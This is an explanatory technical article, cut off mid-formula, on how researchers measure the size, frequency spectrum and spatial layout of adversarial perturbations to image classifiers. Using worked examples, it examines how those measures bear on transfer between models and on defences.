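# Measuring the frequency content and spatial layout of adversarial perturbations, and what the measures say about transfer between models

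## What is an adversarial perturbation, and why measure its structure?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes an image classifier give a wrong answer. The clean image x and the adversarial image x* are arrays of pixel values with the same shape, and the perturbation is their pixel-by-pixel difference, δ = x* − x. Szegedy and colleagues described such changes for deep networks in 2014, and noticed that a perturbation made for one classifier often misleads another. NIST, the US standards institute, now lists evasion attacks, which include these perturbations, among the main types of attack on machine learning.

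An untargeted attack succeeds when the model outputs any wrong class. A targeted attack is harder because the model must output the class the attacker chose beforehand.

### Size

Any classifier will fail if the change is large enough, so researchers set a budget ε, the largest change they allow. "Largest" needs a norm, a rule that turns the whole array δ into one number. Four are common:

- ℓ0 counts the entries of δ that differ from zero.
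- ℓ1 adds up their absolute values.
- ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of their squares.
- ℓ∞ is the largest absolute value among them.

Most work on transfer limits the ℓ∞ norm, typically to 16/255, so no colour channel of any pixel changes by more than 16 levels on the 0–255 brightness scale. The ℓ2 norm grows with the number of pixels, so to compare images of different sizes, researchers divide the sum of squared changes by the number of entries before taking the square root. This gives the root mean square error (RMSE), which is roughly the typical change per entry.

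### Transfer

An attacker with full access to a model can compute δ from the gradient of its loss, the number that training drives down and an attack drives up. FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, does this in one step that moves nearly every pixel by the whole budget. PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps. Without access, the attacker needs a stand-in. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *BlackboxBench*, write the procedure as

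$$\delta = \underset{\|z\|_p \le \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(f'(x+z),\,y),$$

where f′ is the surrogate model, y the true label and L the loss. The target model f appears nowhere in the formula. The attacker computes δ on f′, adds it to the image, and hopes.

The transfer rate is the share of perturbed images that fool the target. For N images, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Image Examples*, define it as

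$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(f(x^*_n)\neq y_n\big),$$

where the indicator **1** equals 1 if the target errs and 0 if it does not. Suppose an evaluator perturbs ten photographs. The target classified eight of them correctly when they were clean. Now it gets five wrong: three new failures, plus the two old ones with the same wrong labels as before. The formula gives 5/10, or 50%. An evaluator who first threw out the photographs that the target already misread would report 3/8, or 37.5%. One who counts changed predictions would report 3/10.

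Papers also differ in how they choose test images. Zhao and colleagues picked 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, that all four of their main models classified correctly when clean. *Measuring the Transferability of $\ell_\infty$ Attacks by the $\ell_2$ Norm* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2021) excluded only the images that the surrogate misclassified, so its count includes images that the target model gets wrong even without a perturbation. Nearly all reported transfer rates are for untargeted attacks. When Zhao and colleagues tried three momentum-based attacks that aimed for a chosen class, the success rates of two stayed below 3% and the best averaged 9.4%.

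The surrogate and the target may have different architectures. A convolutional network (CNN) slides small filters over the image, using the same filters at every position, in many stacked layers. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into square patches and combines information from all of them at once, using self-attention. Transfer from CNNs to a ViT is hard. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, simply using a ViT as the target ranked about fourth among nine purpose-built defences. But architecture alone does not determine transfer. Zheng and colleagues tested 144 surrogate–target pairs from four model families and found high transfer between ConvNeXt, a modern CNN, and Swin, a transformer.

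Zheng and colleagues report that perturbations also transfer better between two models with the same kind of training. In adversarial training, developers compute perturbations while the model is learning and teach it the correct labels for the perturbed images. Standard training does not include this step.

### The shared subspace

The early explanation of transfer is geometric. An image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, and a perturbation moves that point some distance in some direction. The perturbation works if it moves the point across the model's decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) set out to count the directions that work.

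They looked for mutually perpendicular perturbations that each stay within an ℓ2 budget ε and raise the loss by at least some amount γ. To a first approximation, a direction qualifies if the cosine of its angle with the gradient g is at least α = γ/(ε‖g‖). The squared cosines between g and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² of them can qualify. With α = 0.2, as many as 25 can qualify.

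On MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, they found about 44 such directions per image for one fully connected network (a plain network without convolutions), and about 25 of those also fooled a second one. Random mixtures of the perturbations fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. With two convolutional networks, they found about 15 directions for the first, and only 2 transferred to the second. The often-quoted figure of 25 dimensions comes from the one pair of fully connected networks.

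The team also measured how far apart the boundaries of two models lie. Along the adversarial direction, the surrogate's boundary was on average 1.64 from the clean image, and the gap between it and the target's boundary was 0.32. Adversarial training of the target widened the gap only to 0.63, and a perturbation of length 5 reaches well beyond these distances. But spread over a 28×28 digit, that length gives an RMSE of about 46 brightness levels out of 255, far above anything in the ImageNet work. At 16/255 on ImageNet, Zhao and colleagues found two adversarially trained targets effective against every attack except one, which used an adversarially trained surrogate. Transfer can also fail between weak models. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which perturbations did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic classifier.

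Counting shared directions does not show what those directions look like as images. The measurement of structure begins with this point, which Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) made about the subspace work in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*.

### Why size is not enough

The size of a perturbation explains a good deal of how well it transfers, so some of the apparent advantage of stronger transfer attacks comes from larger perturbations. Under the same ℓ∞ limit of 16, Chen and colleagues found an RMSE of about 7 for PGD and about 12 for its momentum variants, while FGSM's RMSE is nearly 16. The attacks with larger ℓ2 norms transferred better, and adding a loss term that increased the ℓ2 norm improved transfer in every case. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) found the same on commercial cloud services, where transfer followed the ℓ2 norm and not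 the ℓ∞ norm.

Perturbations with identical norms can look different. For example, one might brighten the left half of a grey image by 16 levels and darken the right half by 16, while another applies +16 and −16 to alternating pixels in a checkerboard. The first looks like uneven lighting with an edge down the middle, and the second looks like fine grain. They differ in spatial frequency, the rate at which brightness rises and falls across the image. Broad shading is low-frequency, while pixel-to-pixel alternation is the highest frequency an image can hold.

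Which of two models is more robust can depend on the frequency of the noise, even when its size is fixed. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) added single-frequency noise with a fixed ℓ2 norm of 4 to small photographs and recorded the models' errors. A standard model was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. An adversarially trained model withstood high frequencies far better but did slightly worse at the lowest. When the noise was confined to a narrow low-frequency band at norm 8, the standard model's error rate was less than half that of the adversarially trained one.

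Tsuzuku and Sato added a single wave pattern to every ImageNet photograph, with an ℓ∞ limit of 10/255, and tested four CNNs. The pattern changed between 35% and 50% of the predictions, while random noise under the same limit changed 8% to 12%. They did not match the ℓ2 norms, but even random noise with a limit of 20/255 changed only 15% to 20%. If that noise was uniform within its limits, it was larger than the wave pattern in ℓ2 norm as well as ℓ∞, because its RMSE was about 11.5/255 and a perturbation capped at 10/255 cannot have an RMSE above 10/255.

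Neither experiment tests transfer in the strict sense, because Yin and colleagues used no surrogate, and Tsuzuku and Sato chose their frequency by looking at how all four networks responded. But the experiments show that two perturbations of equal size can have very unequal effects, and that the more harmful one can harm several models at once.

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found that almost all of the seven attacks they tested transferred about equally well when each was stopped at an RMSE of 15. This is evidence against crediting the choice of attack algorithm, but it is weaker evidence about structure. With an RMSE of 15 and a limit of 16 per entry, nearly every entry is close to its limit, so the perturbations can differ in little except their pattern of plus and minus signs. All seven algorithms took those signs from gradients of the same surrogate, and the experiment did not compare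 smooth perturbations with grainy ones.

### From pixels to frequencies

The two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform makes "how much of each frequency" exact. For one colour channel of an N×N image, it is

$$\hat\delta_{u,v}=\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\delta_{m,n}\,e^{-2\pi i(um+vn)/N}.$$

Each pair (u, v) stands for a wave with u cycles down the image and v cycles across. The formula multiplies δ by that wave and adds up the products, so the coefficient is large when δ rises and falls in step with the wave. The coefficient is a complex number whose size gives the strength of the wave and whose angle gives the position of the crests. At u = v = 0 the wave is flat, and the coefficient is the sum of δ. Because pixel values are real numbers, the coefficients at (u, v) and (N−u, N−v) always have the same size, and the two together describe one visible wave. The fastest wave along each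 axis has N/2 cycles, and indices above N/2 repeat slower waves in mirror image.

Energy, in this field, means the sum of squares. Parseval's theorem guarantees that the transform neither creates nor destroys it:

$$\sum_{m,n}|\delta_{m,n}|^2=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{u,v}|\hat\delta_{u,v}|^2.$$

The reason is that the waves, scaled to unit length, are all at right angles to one another, so the transform only changes the axes along which one describes δ. This is what makes it legitimate to say that some percentage of a perturbation lies above a given frequency. A row of four pixels is enough to check it by hand (the factor is then 1/4):

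| δ | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | Energy at 0 cycles | 1 cycle | 2 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4, −4, −4) | 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| (4, −4, 4, −4) | 4 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 64 |
| (8, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 16 |

The energies in each row add up to 64, the square of the ℓ2 norm. The perturbations (4, 4, −4, −4) and (4, −4, 4, −4) have the same ℓp norm for every p, but they have no energy at any common frequency. The single changed pixel has the same ℓ2 norm as both, and it has energy at every frequency because a change in one spot is a sum of waves of all frequencies. Parseval's theorem applies only to the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm isn't conserved in this way, and removing some frequencies from a perturbation can raise its largest pixel value.

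Many papers use the discrete cosine transform (DCT) instead, the transform behind JPEG compression. It builds the image from cosines alone, so its coefficients are real numbers without mirror pairs. For a row of N pixels,

$$C_k=c_k\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}\delta_n\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi(n+\tfrac12)k}{N}\right),\qquad c_0=\sqrt{1/N},\quad c_k=\sqrt{2/N}\ \text{for } k>0,$$

and for an image one applies it along the rows and then the columns. With these scale factors it conserves energy too, with no extra division. The Fourier transform treats the image as if its right edge joined its left, which can produce a false jump at the border; the DCT reflects the image at its edges and avoids this. The two do not give identical breakdowns. For the alternating row (4, −4, 4, −4), the Fourier transform puts all the energy at the top frequency, while the DCT puts 85% there and 15% at its lowest non-zero one. A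 percentage of "high-frequency energy" therefore means little until one knows which transform produced it.

The structure of CNNs gives another reason to measure frequencies. A convolution that wraps around at the edges can shift a wave and change its strength, but not its frequency. Tsuzuku and Sato proved that for a stack of such layers with nothing non-linear between them, one of the input patterns that disturb the output most is always a single-frequency wave. Real networks are non-linear, so the proof only motivates measuring frequencies in them, and the evidence has to come from experiments.

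### What evaluators and defenders want from the measures

Evaluators need to know whether two attacks with the same budget are comparable. Zhao and colleagues ran 23 transfer attacks with a budget of 16/255 and scored the resulting images on five measures of visible difference. Almost all the attacks were easier to see than plain PGD, and the more transferable attacks tended to be more visible. The perturbations were also distinctive enough for a classifier trained on the adversarial images to identify the attack correctly 60% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing among the 24 candidates (including PGD).

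Structure matters more directly to defenders, because a defence can work against one kind of structure and fail against another. Zhao and colleagues tested two systems that clean an image before classification. NRP, trained on smooth, object-like perturbations, removed low-frequency perturbations well but did much worse on high-frequency ones. DiffPure, which adds random noise and then removes it, had the reverse weakness. NRP's robustness ranged from 2.0% to 93.3% depending on the attack. A defender would learn almost nothing from an average over that range, but could use the perturbation's frequency content or its layout across the image to judge which end of the range to expect.

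Model builders use the same tools to compare networks. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) follows the single-frequency test of Yin and colleagues on networks with 90% of their parameters removed. It averages the loss of performance over all frequencies to get one robustness score per network.

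## How is the frequency content of a perturbation measured?

The Fourier transform turns a perturbation into a grid of coefficients, and the squared magnitudes of those coefficients make up its power spectrum. For a 224×224 photograph, the usual size in ImageNet work, the spectrum has 50,176 values per colour channel. That is too many to compare by eye, so researchers reduce them to a curve, a few percentages or a single number. Their methods differ, and two papers can give the same name to quantities that behave quite differently.

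### Five measures

Most of the measures begin by dividing each coefficient's energy by the total:

$$p_{u,v}=\frac{|\hat\delta_{u,v}|^2}{\sum_{k,l}|\hat\delta_{k,l}|^2}.$$

These shares add up to 1. Doubling δ leaves them unchanged, so they describe a perturbation's structure separately from its size. Each coefficient also needs a frequency. Allowing for the mirror images above N/2, the number of cycles along one axis is ū = min(u, N−u), and likewise for v. The frequency of the wave, whichever way it runs, is then

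$$r_{u,v}=\sqrt{\bar u^2+\bar v^2}\ \text{ cycles per image.}$$

The radially averaged power spectrum keeps the most detail. It ignores the direction of the waves and shows only how energy depends on frequency:

$$P(r)=\frac{1}{n_r}\sum_{(u,v)\,\in\,\text{ring } r}|\hat\delta_{u,v}|^2,$$

where ring r contains the n_r coefficients at about that frequency. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, compute it from the transform of each colour channel. Their frequency scale runs from 0, the mean of the perturbation, to 1, the Nyquist frequency (N/2 cycles along an axis).

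A band's energy share is the sum of p over all coefficients whose frequency falls inside the band. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, use octaves, which are bands whose upper limit is twice the lower. Their bands run from 3.5 to 7 cycles per image, 7 to 14, and so on up to 56 to 112, with one more for everything below 3.5. The high-frequency share is the sum of p over all coefficients above a cutoff frequency.

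The spectral centroid is the average frequency, with each coefficient weighted by its energy, and spectral entropy is Shannon's formula applied to the shares:

$$\text{centroid}=\sum_{u,v} r_{u,v}\,p_{u,v},\qquad H=-\sum_{u,v}p_{u,v}\log_2 p_{u,v}.$$

Entropy over K coefficients ranges from 0 bits, when one coefficient holds all the energy, to log₂K bits, when all K hold equal shares.

### Three patterns by hand

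Three perturbations of a 4×4 grey image show how the measures differ. Pattern A is a checkerboard of +ε and −ε. Pattern B has +ε in its left half and −ε in its right half. Pattern C changes only one interior pixel, by an amount c.

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}+&-&+&-\\-&+&-&+\\+&-&+&-\\-&+&-&+\end{pmatrix}\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}+&+&-&-\\+&+&-&-\\+&+&-&-\\+&+&-&-\end{pmatrix}\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&c&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

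The wave with u = v = 2 is itself a checkerboard of +1 and −1. Multiplying the checkerboard perturbation by this wave gives +ε at all sixteen pixels, which sum to a coefficient of 16ε. Parseval's theorem requires dividing the squared coefficient, 256ε², by N² = 16, which gives 16ε². This is the total energy of the perturbation (sixteen pixels at ε² each), so every other coefficient is zero.

All four rows of pattern B are the same, so only waves with u = 0 can contribute. For v = 1, the transform multiplies the row (ε, ε, −ε, −ε) by (1, −i, −1, i), and the products add up to (2 − 2i)ε. Four rows give (8 − 8i)ε, whose squared size is 128ε², or 8ε² after the division by 16. The mirror coefficient at v = 3 contributes another 8ε², and the two add up to the pattern's total squared size of 16ε².

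In pattern C, only one pixel contributes to each sum, and the factor multiplying it always has size 1. So all sixteen coefficients have size |c|, and each holds 1/16 of the energy.

A coefficient counts as "high" if either of its frequency indices is at the maximum, which here is 2. Seven of the sixteen coefficients are high, because four have u = 2, four have v = 2, and one coefficient is in both groups.

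| | A: checkerboard | B: two halves | C: one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients with energy | (2, 2) | (0, 1) and (0, 3) | all 16 |
| High-frequency share | 100% | 0% | 7/16 (44%) |
| Spectral centroid, cycles per image | 2.83 | 1 | 1.59 |
| Spectral entropy, bits | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The finest-grained of the three patterns has the lowest entropy. Entropy measures how evenly energy is spread across the spectrum, not which frequencies hold it. Shuffling the sixteen coefficients would change the centroid and the high-frequency share but not the entropy. High spectral entropy therefore does not show whether a perturbation is high-frequency or low-frequency.

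The single pixel is the most localised change possible, and it has the flattest spectrum possible.

Pattern B has an entropy of 1 bit only because the calculation counts its two coefficients separately, although they are a mirror pair. Counting each such pair once gives 0 bits for both A and B and 3.25 bits for C.

The tiny grid also makes pattern B's spectrum simpler than it would be on a larger image. On four pixels, two plus signs followed by two minus signs are exact samples of a single wave. On an image 224 pixels wide, the sharp edge down the middle adds waves with 3, 5, 7 and more cycles. The one-cycle wave then holds 81% of the energy, though only about 0.6% lies above 56 cycles.

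### The block-DCT version

Researchers who care about JPEG compression often compute the high-frequency share from the discrete cosine transform of small blocks. Cho, Ko and Kang (2026), in *SRAP*, do this for perturbations meant to protect photographs of faces against face-swapping software. They cut each colour channel into 8×8 blocks, apply the DCT to every block, and compute

$$\text{HF}(\delta)=\frac{\text{energy of the high coefficients, over all blocks and channels}}{\text{energy of all coefficients, over all blocks and channels}}.$$

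The cutoff comes from the standard JPEG table for brightness, which sets how coarsely the compressor rounds each of the 64 coefficients. A coefficient counts as high-frequency if its entry in the table is 40 or more. They also report a "frequency rate", which is low-frequency energy divided by high-frequency energy. If the high-frequency share is h, this rate is (1 − h)/h, the same information on a different scale. The rate is 1 when h is 50%, but it becomes very large when h is close to zero, where a tiny change in h can double it.

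On ten face images, Cho and colleagues measured a high-frequency share of 42% for plain PGD perturbations, and they describe high-frequency patterns as a substantial part of the noise. But their measure counts a coefficient as high-frequency if its entry in the JPEG table is 40 or more, which is true of 41 of the 64 entries. White noise, in which every pixel gets an independent random value, has the same average energy in every coefficient, so its high-frequency share would be 41/64, or 64%. By this measure, the PGD perturbations have a smaller share of high-frequency energy than white noise. Any high-frequency share can be checked in the same way by comparing it with the fraction of coefficients counted as high, which is the average share for white noise.

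The measure is more informative when the same mask is applied to different perturbations. Cho and colleagues split each perturbation using a singular value decomposition, which expresses a grid of numbers as a sum of simple patterns (each a column multiplied by a row), ordered from most to least energy. The 50 strongest of the 512 patterns held 83% of the energy. High frequencies made up 31% of the energy in those 50 patterns and 93% in the rest. On average, the spectral centroid and high-frequency share of individual patterns rose as the patterns got weaker, then levelled off.

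Small blocks cannot separate one low frequency from another. Cho and colleagues' images are 512 pixels wide, so a wave with ten cycles across the image completes less than a sixth of a cycle inside a block and looks like a constant or a gentle slope there. Broad shading and medium-sized blotches both end up in each block's mean and its lowest few coefficients, so the block version does little more than separate fine grain from everything else.

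The DCT also gives different answers for the three patterns. Treat the 4×4 image as one block, and again call a coefficient high if either index is at its maximum (3, for a four-point DCT):

| | A: checkerboard | B: two halves | C: one interior pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-frequency share, Fourier | 100% | 0% | 44% |
| High-frequency share, DCT | 98% | 15% | 67% |
| Spectral entropy, Fourier | 0 | 1 | 4 |
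| Spectral entropy, DCT | 1.2 | 0.6 | 3.6 |

The entropies of A and B have swapped order. The cosines in the DCT have their crests in fixed places, so a wave with crests elsewhere takes several cosines to describe. For the same reason, the high-frequency share of the changed pixel now depends on its position. The share is 67% in the interior and 14% in a corner, and the average over all sixteen positions is again 7/16.

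### Choices that change the number

The choice of cutoff matters most for perturbations with flat spectra. Pattern C's high-frequency share is 11/16 if "high" means more than one cycle per image, 7/16 if it means two or more, and 5/16 if it means more than two. Patterns A and B stay at 100% and 0% at all three cutoffs.

The measurement also depends on the shape of the cutoff. On a large image, a square region that reaches halfway to the Nyquist frequency along each axis leaves out 75% of the energy of white noise, while a circle with the same reach leaves out 80%.

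Circular bands can also miss the corners of the spectrum. On a 224×224 image, waves along an axis have at most 112 cycles, but diagonal waves have up to 158, and about a fifth of all coefficients lie beyond 112. The bands of Shao and colleagues stop at 112, so they would miss a pixel-by-pixel checkerboard, which sits in the far corner of the spectrum.

Rings can also mislead, because outer rings contain more coefficients than inner ones. White noise gives a flat curve if one averages within each ring, but a curve that climbs with frequency if one sums. Shao and colleagues describe this step as averaging in their methods and as summing in their results. Up to 112 cycles, summing puts 75% of white noise in the top octave, while averaging and then taking the area under the curve puts 50% there. So a curve that climbs towards high frequencies shows a preference for them only if it plots averages.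 The choice matters much less when comparing models measured in the same way, which is mainly what Shao and colleagues want to do.

The mean component, the coefficient at u = v = 0, shows whether the perturbation brightens or darkens the image as a whole. A checkerboard that alternates between +ε and 0 is a uniform brightening of ε/2 plus a checkerboard of ±ε/2, each with half the energy. Its high-frequency share is 50% with the mean included and 100% without it. Shao and colleagues remove the mean, whereas the formula of Cho and colleagues counts it as low-frequency. For pattern C, removing the mean only raises the high-frequency share from 7/16 to 7/15 and lowers the entropy from 4 bits to 3.9.

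A colour image has three channels, which can be combined before or after the transform, or kept separate. Shao and colleagues compute a power spectrum for each of red, green and blue, then average the three. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) instead concatenates the three spectra as input to a classifier that detects attacked images. These are spectra of whole images rather than of δ, because a detector has no clean copy to subtract. Combining the channels before the transform is riskier, because changes in different channels can cancel. If a perturbation adds a checkerboard to the red channel and subtracts the same one from the green, averaging the perturbation across channels gives zero at every pixel, and the measurement misses it even if it is strong.

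The order of steps also matters when averaging over images. Suppose one image has a checkerboard perturbation of ±2 and another has a two-halves pattern of ±1. Their high-frequency shares average 50%, but adding up the energies first gives a share of 80%, because the checkerboard has four times the energy. Shao and colleagues convert each spectrum to shares before averaging, which gives every image the same weight. They include only perturbations that turned a correct prediction into a wrong one, about 1,900 per model.

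Shaar and colleagues average over 100 images and note that the perturbations in their plot differ in total size from method to method. Judging by the signal-to-noise ratios they report, their own attack's perturbations have about 2.3 times the energy of those from GI-FGSM, a momentum variant of FGSM, when the surrogate is the CNN ResNet-50. Where curves show raw power, readers should therefore compare their slopes, not their heights.

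An average spectrum can also be much flatter than any of the spectra that went into it. For example, a checkerboard on one image and one-pixel-wide stripes on another each have an entropy of 0 bits, but their average spectrum has two nonzero coefficients and an entropy of 1 bit. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports average spectra for PGD perturbations of 2,000 test images. These averages show which frequencies tend to contain the most energy, but not whether each perturbation has a broad spectrum or many have narrow spectra at different frequencies.

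Entropy also depends on how the bins are defined. Pattern C has 4 bits over its sixteen coefficients but only 2.4 over the six rings they form, and pattern B drops from 1 bit to 0. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (Irshad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sorts the energy into orientation bins, which group waves by direction rather than frequency. Concentric ripples on a pond have nearly the same frequency everywhere but run in all directions, so their entropy would be high with orientation bins and close to zero with rings. The number of bins also limits how high the entropy can be. The highest entropy the paper reports, 16.5, would need more than 92,000 bins if the unit is bits, which is hard to reconcile with any ordinary division by direction. Comparing that number with an entropy from another paper would be unwise.

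### Energy against log-magnitude

Coefficients differ so much in size that a picture of a raw spectrum is usually a few bright dots on black, so researchers display the logarithm of the magnitude instead. Using logarithms in a picture or on a plot's axis is harmless, but a ratio of *sums* of logarithms is a different quantity from a ratio of energies.

*TESSER* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) presents an attack that computes perturbations on vision transformers and applies a slight Gaussian blur at every step to suppress fine grain. To check that the blur works, Guesmi and Shafique calculate the high-frequency energy ratio, which is the proportion of each perturbation's log-magnitude spectrum that lies outside a central circle. The ratio is about 53–56% for ATT, the earlier attack they use as a baseline, 52–55% for TESSER without the blur, and 45–47% for TESSER with the blur.

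This does not mean that the high-frequency share of the energy fell from a bit over half to a bit under half, as a small example shows. Suppose a perturbation consists of a slow wave and a checkerboard, each with a coefficient of size 1,000, so that half the energy is high-frequency. Blurring it once with TESSER's settings, a 3×3 kernel with a standard deviation of 0.5 pixels, barely changes the slow wave but shrinks the checkerboard's coefficient to about 330.

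| | Before the blur | After the blur |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient sizes (slow, checkerboard) | 1,000 and 1,000 | 1,000 and 330 |
| Energy share of the checkerboard | 50% | 10% |
| Base-10 logarithms of the sizes | 3 and 3 | 3 and 2.52 |
| Log-magnitude share of the checkerboard | 50% | 46% |

TESSER's abstract claims that its blur gives "a 12% reduction in high-frequency energy", but the 12% is a change in logarithms, not in energy. The true reduction could well be much larger, since a fivefold drop in the energy share appears as a drop of only four points in the log ratio. We can't calculate the actual reduction, because the log ratio doesn't give us enough information to recover the energies.

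The log ratio also depends on the size of the perturbation, which an energy share does not. If the blurred example were a hundred times weaker, with coefficients of 10 and 3.3, the checkerboard's log-magnitude share would drop from 46% to 34%, although the pattern would be the same. Even storing pixel values on a scale of 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255 would change the share.

We can learn very little from the level of 53–56%, because logarithms make most spectra look nearly flat, and for a flat spectrum the ratio is just the fraction of coefficients outside the circle. The direction of the change is more believable, since all three versions of the attack had the same budget and Guesmi and Shafique measured them in the same way. The blur did make the perturbations smoother, but we can't determine from the ratio how much smoother they are or whether that is why they transfer better.

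### Change relative to the image

All the measures so far describe δ on its own. We can also measure how much δ changes each frequency of the image, and the results can be very different.

Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, took 512 ImageNet photographs and attacked five networks with PGD and with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. They then compared the Fourier coefficients of each clean image with those of its adversarial version. They treated each coefficient's amplitude (its size) and phase (its angle) separately. For amplitude they computed the average of

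$$\left|\frac{|\hat x^*_{u,v}|-|\hat x_{u,v}|}{|\hat x_{u,v}|}\right|,$$

the change as a fraction of what was there before. It rose more or less steadily with frequency, and so did the change in phase.

They divide by the image's own amplitude because natural images have very little energy at high frequencies. Pei and colleagues give the amplitude as proportional to r^(−α), with α typically 2 or 3. That is steep. An exponent of about 2 more often describes the power of natural images, the square of the amplitude, which would make α about 1. Either way, the division has a strong effect. Suppose an image has an amplitude of 10,000 at one cycle, and a perturbation changes the amplitude by 2 at every frequency:

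| Frequency | Absolute change | Relative change if α = 1 | Relative change if α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle per image | 2 | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| 50 cycles per image | 2 | 1% | 50% |

The perturbation treats both frequencies alike, but the relative change at 50 cycles is 50 or 2,500 times as large.

The phase comparison has the same bias, even though it involves no division. Each coefficient can be drawn as an arrow whose direction is its phase. Adding an arrow of length 2 can turn an arrow of length 10,000 by at most about a hundredth of a degree, but it can turn an arrow of length 4 by up to 30 degrees.

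Pei and colleagues' amplitude measure also leaves out part of the perturbation. The transform of the adversarial image is the transform of the clean image plus the transform of δ, but their amplitudes don't generally add. If a clean coefficient has length 3 and the perturbation's coefficient has length 4 at a right angle to it, their sum has length 5. The amplitude has changed by 2, half the size of the perturbation at that frequency, and the rest appears as a change of phase.

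Relative change is the right quantity for Pei and colleagues, whose defence cleans images before classification, because they need to know which parts of an attacked image they can still trust. The defence keeps the low frequencies because they have changed little relative to their strength in the original image. Relative change is also a reasonable starting point for judging whether a perturbation stands out against its image, but it is the wrong quantity for measuring how an attack distributes its perturbation across frequencies.

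A relative curve rises with frequency whenever the perturbation's spectrum falls off more slowly than the image's, even if most of the perturbation's energy is low-frequency. Suppose the image's amplitude falls with frequency r as 1/r², as Pei and colleagues assume, and the perturbation's falls as 1/r. Between 1 and 112 cycles per image, every octave of the perturbation then has about the same energy, so about half the total lies below 11 cycles. Yet the relative change is 112 times as large at 112 cycles as at 1.

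## How is the layout of a perturbation across the image measured?

A power spectrum can't show which part of the image a perturbation changes. Pattern C, the single changed pixel, has the same flat spectrum wherever the pixel lies, and white noise also has a flat spectrum on average. To tell a single changed pixel from noise spread across the image, we have to look at the pixels themselves.

### Coverage, regions and shape

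The simplest approach is to decide which pixels count as changed and then describe the area they form. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* compares attacks on traffic-sign classifiers with three measures of this kind:

- Coverage is the fraction of pixels whose change |δ| exceeds a threshold t.
- The largest-region ratio is the area of the largest connected changed region divided by the whole changed area.
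- Elongation describes the shape of one region. It is the larger eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the pixels' row and column coordinates, divided by the smaller.

The eigenvalues are the variances along the region's long and short axes, so elongation is roughly the square of the length-to-width ratio. A region three times as long as it is wide has an elongation of about 9.

All three depend on the threshold. Suppose a perturbation changes two 3×3 patches of an 8×8 image, one by 8 brightness levels and the other by 5. A bridge two pixels long and one pixel wide connects the patches, and the perturbation changes it by 2 levels.

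| Threshold t | Changed pixels | Coverage | Largest-region ratio | Elongation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 31% | 1 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 18 | 28% | 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| 6 | 9 | 14% | 1 | 1 |

Raising the threshold can only reduce coverage, but here the largest-region ratio falls and then recovers. At t = 3 the bridge disappears and one long region becomes two squares. At t = 6 only one square is left.

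The largest-region ratio also depends on how "connected" is defined. These measures ignore the signs of the changes, so the checkerboard, pattern A, is one region and its ratio is 1. If all the changes in a region had to have the same sign, the checkerboard would split into 16 regions of one pixel each, and the ratio would be 1/16. If pixels that touch at a corner also counted as neighbours under that same-sign rule, there would be two regions of eight pixels, and the ratio would be 1/2.

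*Adversarial Wear and Tear* reports these values for its own attack, which imitates damage to the sign, and for three attacks that imitate light effects:

| Attack | Coverage | Largest-region ratio | Elongation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser beam | 27% | 0.68 | 2.4 |
| Shadow | 27% | 0.52 | 1.8 |
| Reflected light | 49% | 0.46 | 2.0 |
| Wear and tear | 35% | 0.28 | 1.8 |

The paper defines coverage with "a fixed threshold", whose value matters a great deal for the wear-and-tear attack because a generator network redraws the whole sign. Such a network rarely reproduces every pixel exactly, so a threshold near zero would probably put coverage close to 100%. The elongation of the laser attack is surprisingly low. A straight band covering 27% of a square image would have an elongation of about 14. Averaging over many small, round regions or including a wide glow around the beam would make the number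 much lower. An average over regions also needs a rule for specks and thin lines, because a region one pixel wide has a smaller eigenvalue of zero, which leaves its elongation undefined.

These measures are useful for attacks that change only part of an image, but much less informative about the attacks in most transfer research. FGSM, for example, changes nearly every pixel by the full budget, so at any threshold below the budget its coverage is close to 100% and its largest-region ratio is close to 1.

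### Sparsity

Sparsity measures avoid the threshold by using the sizes of all the changes. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary $\ell_p$ Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, argue that counting non-zero pixels is too strict, because tiny changes are invisible anyway. They use two measures that depend on how unequal the changes are. The Gini index, which economists use for incomes, requires sorting the N absolute changes from smallest to largest, c₁ ≤ … ≤ c_N:

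$$\text{Gini}=1-2\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{c_k}{\|c\|_1}\cdot\frac{N-k+\frac12}{N},\qquad \text{Hoyer}=\frac{\sqrt N-\|c\|_1/\|c\|_2}{\sqrt N-1}.$$

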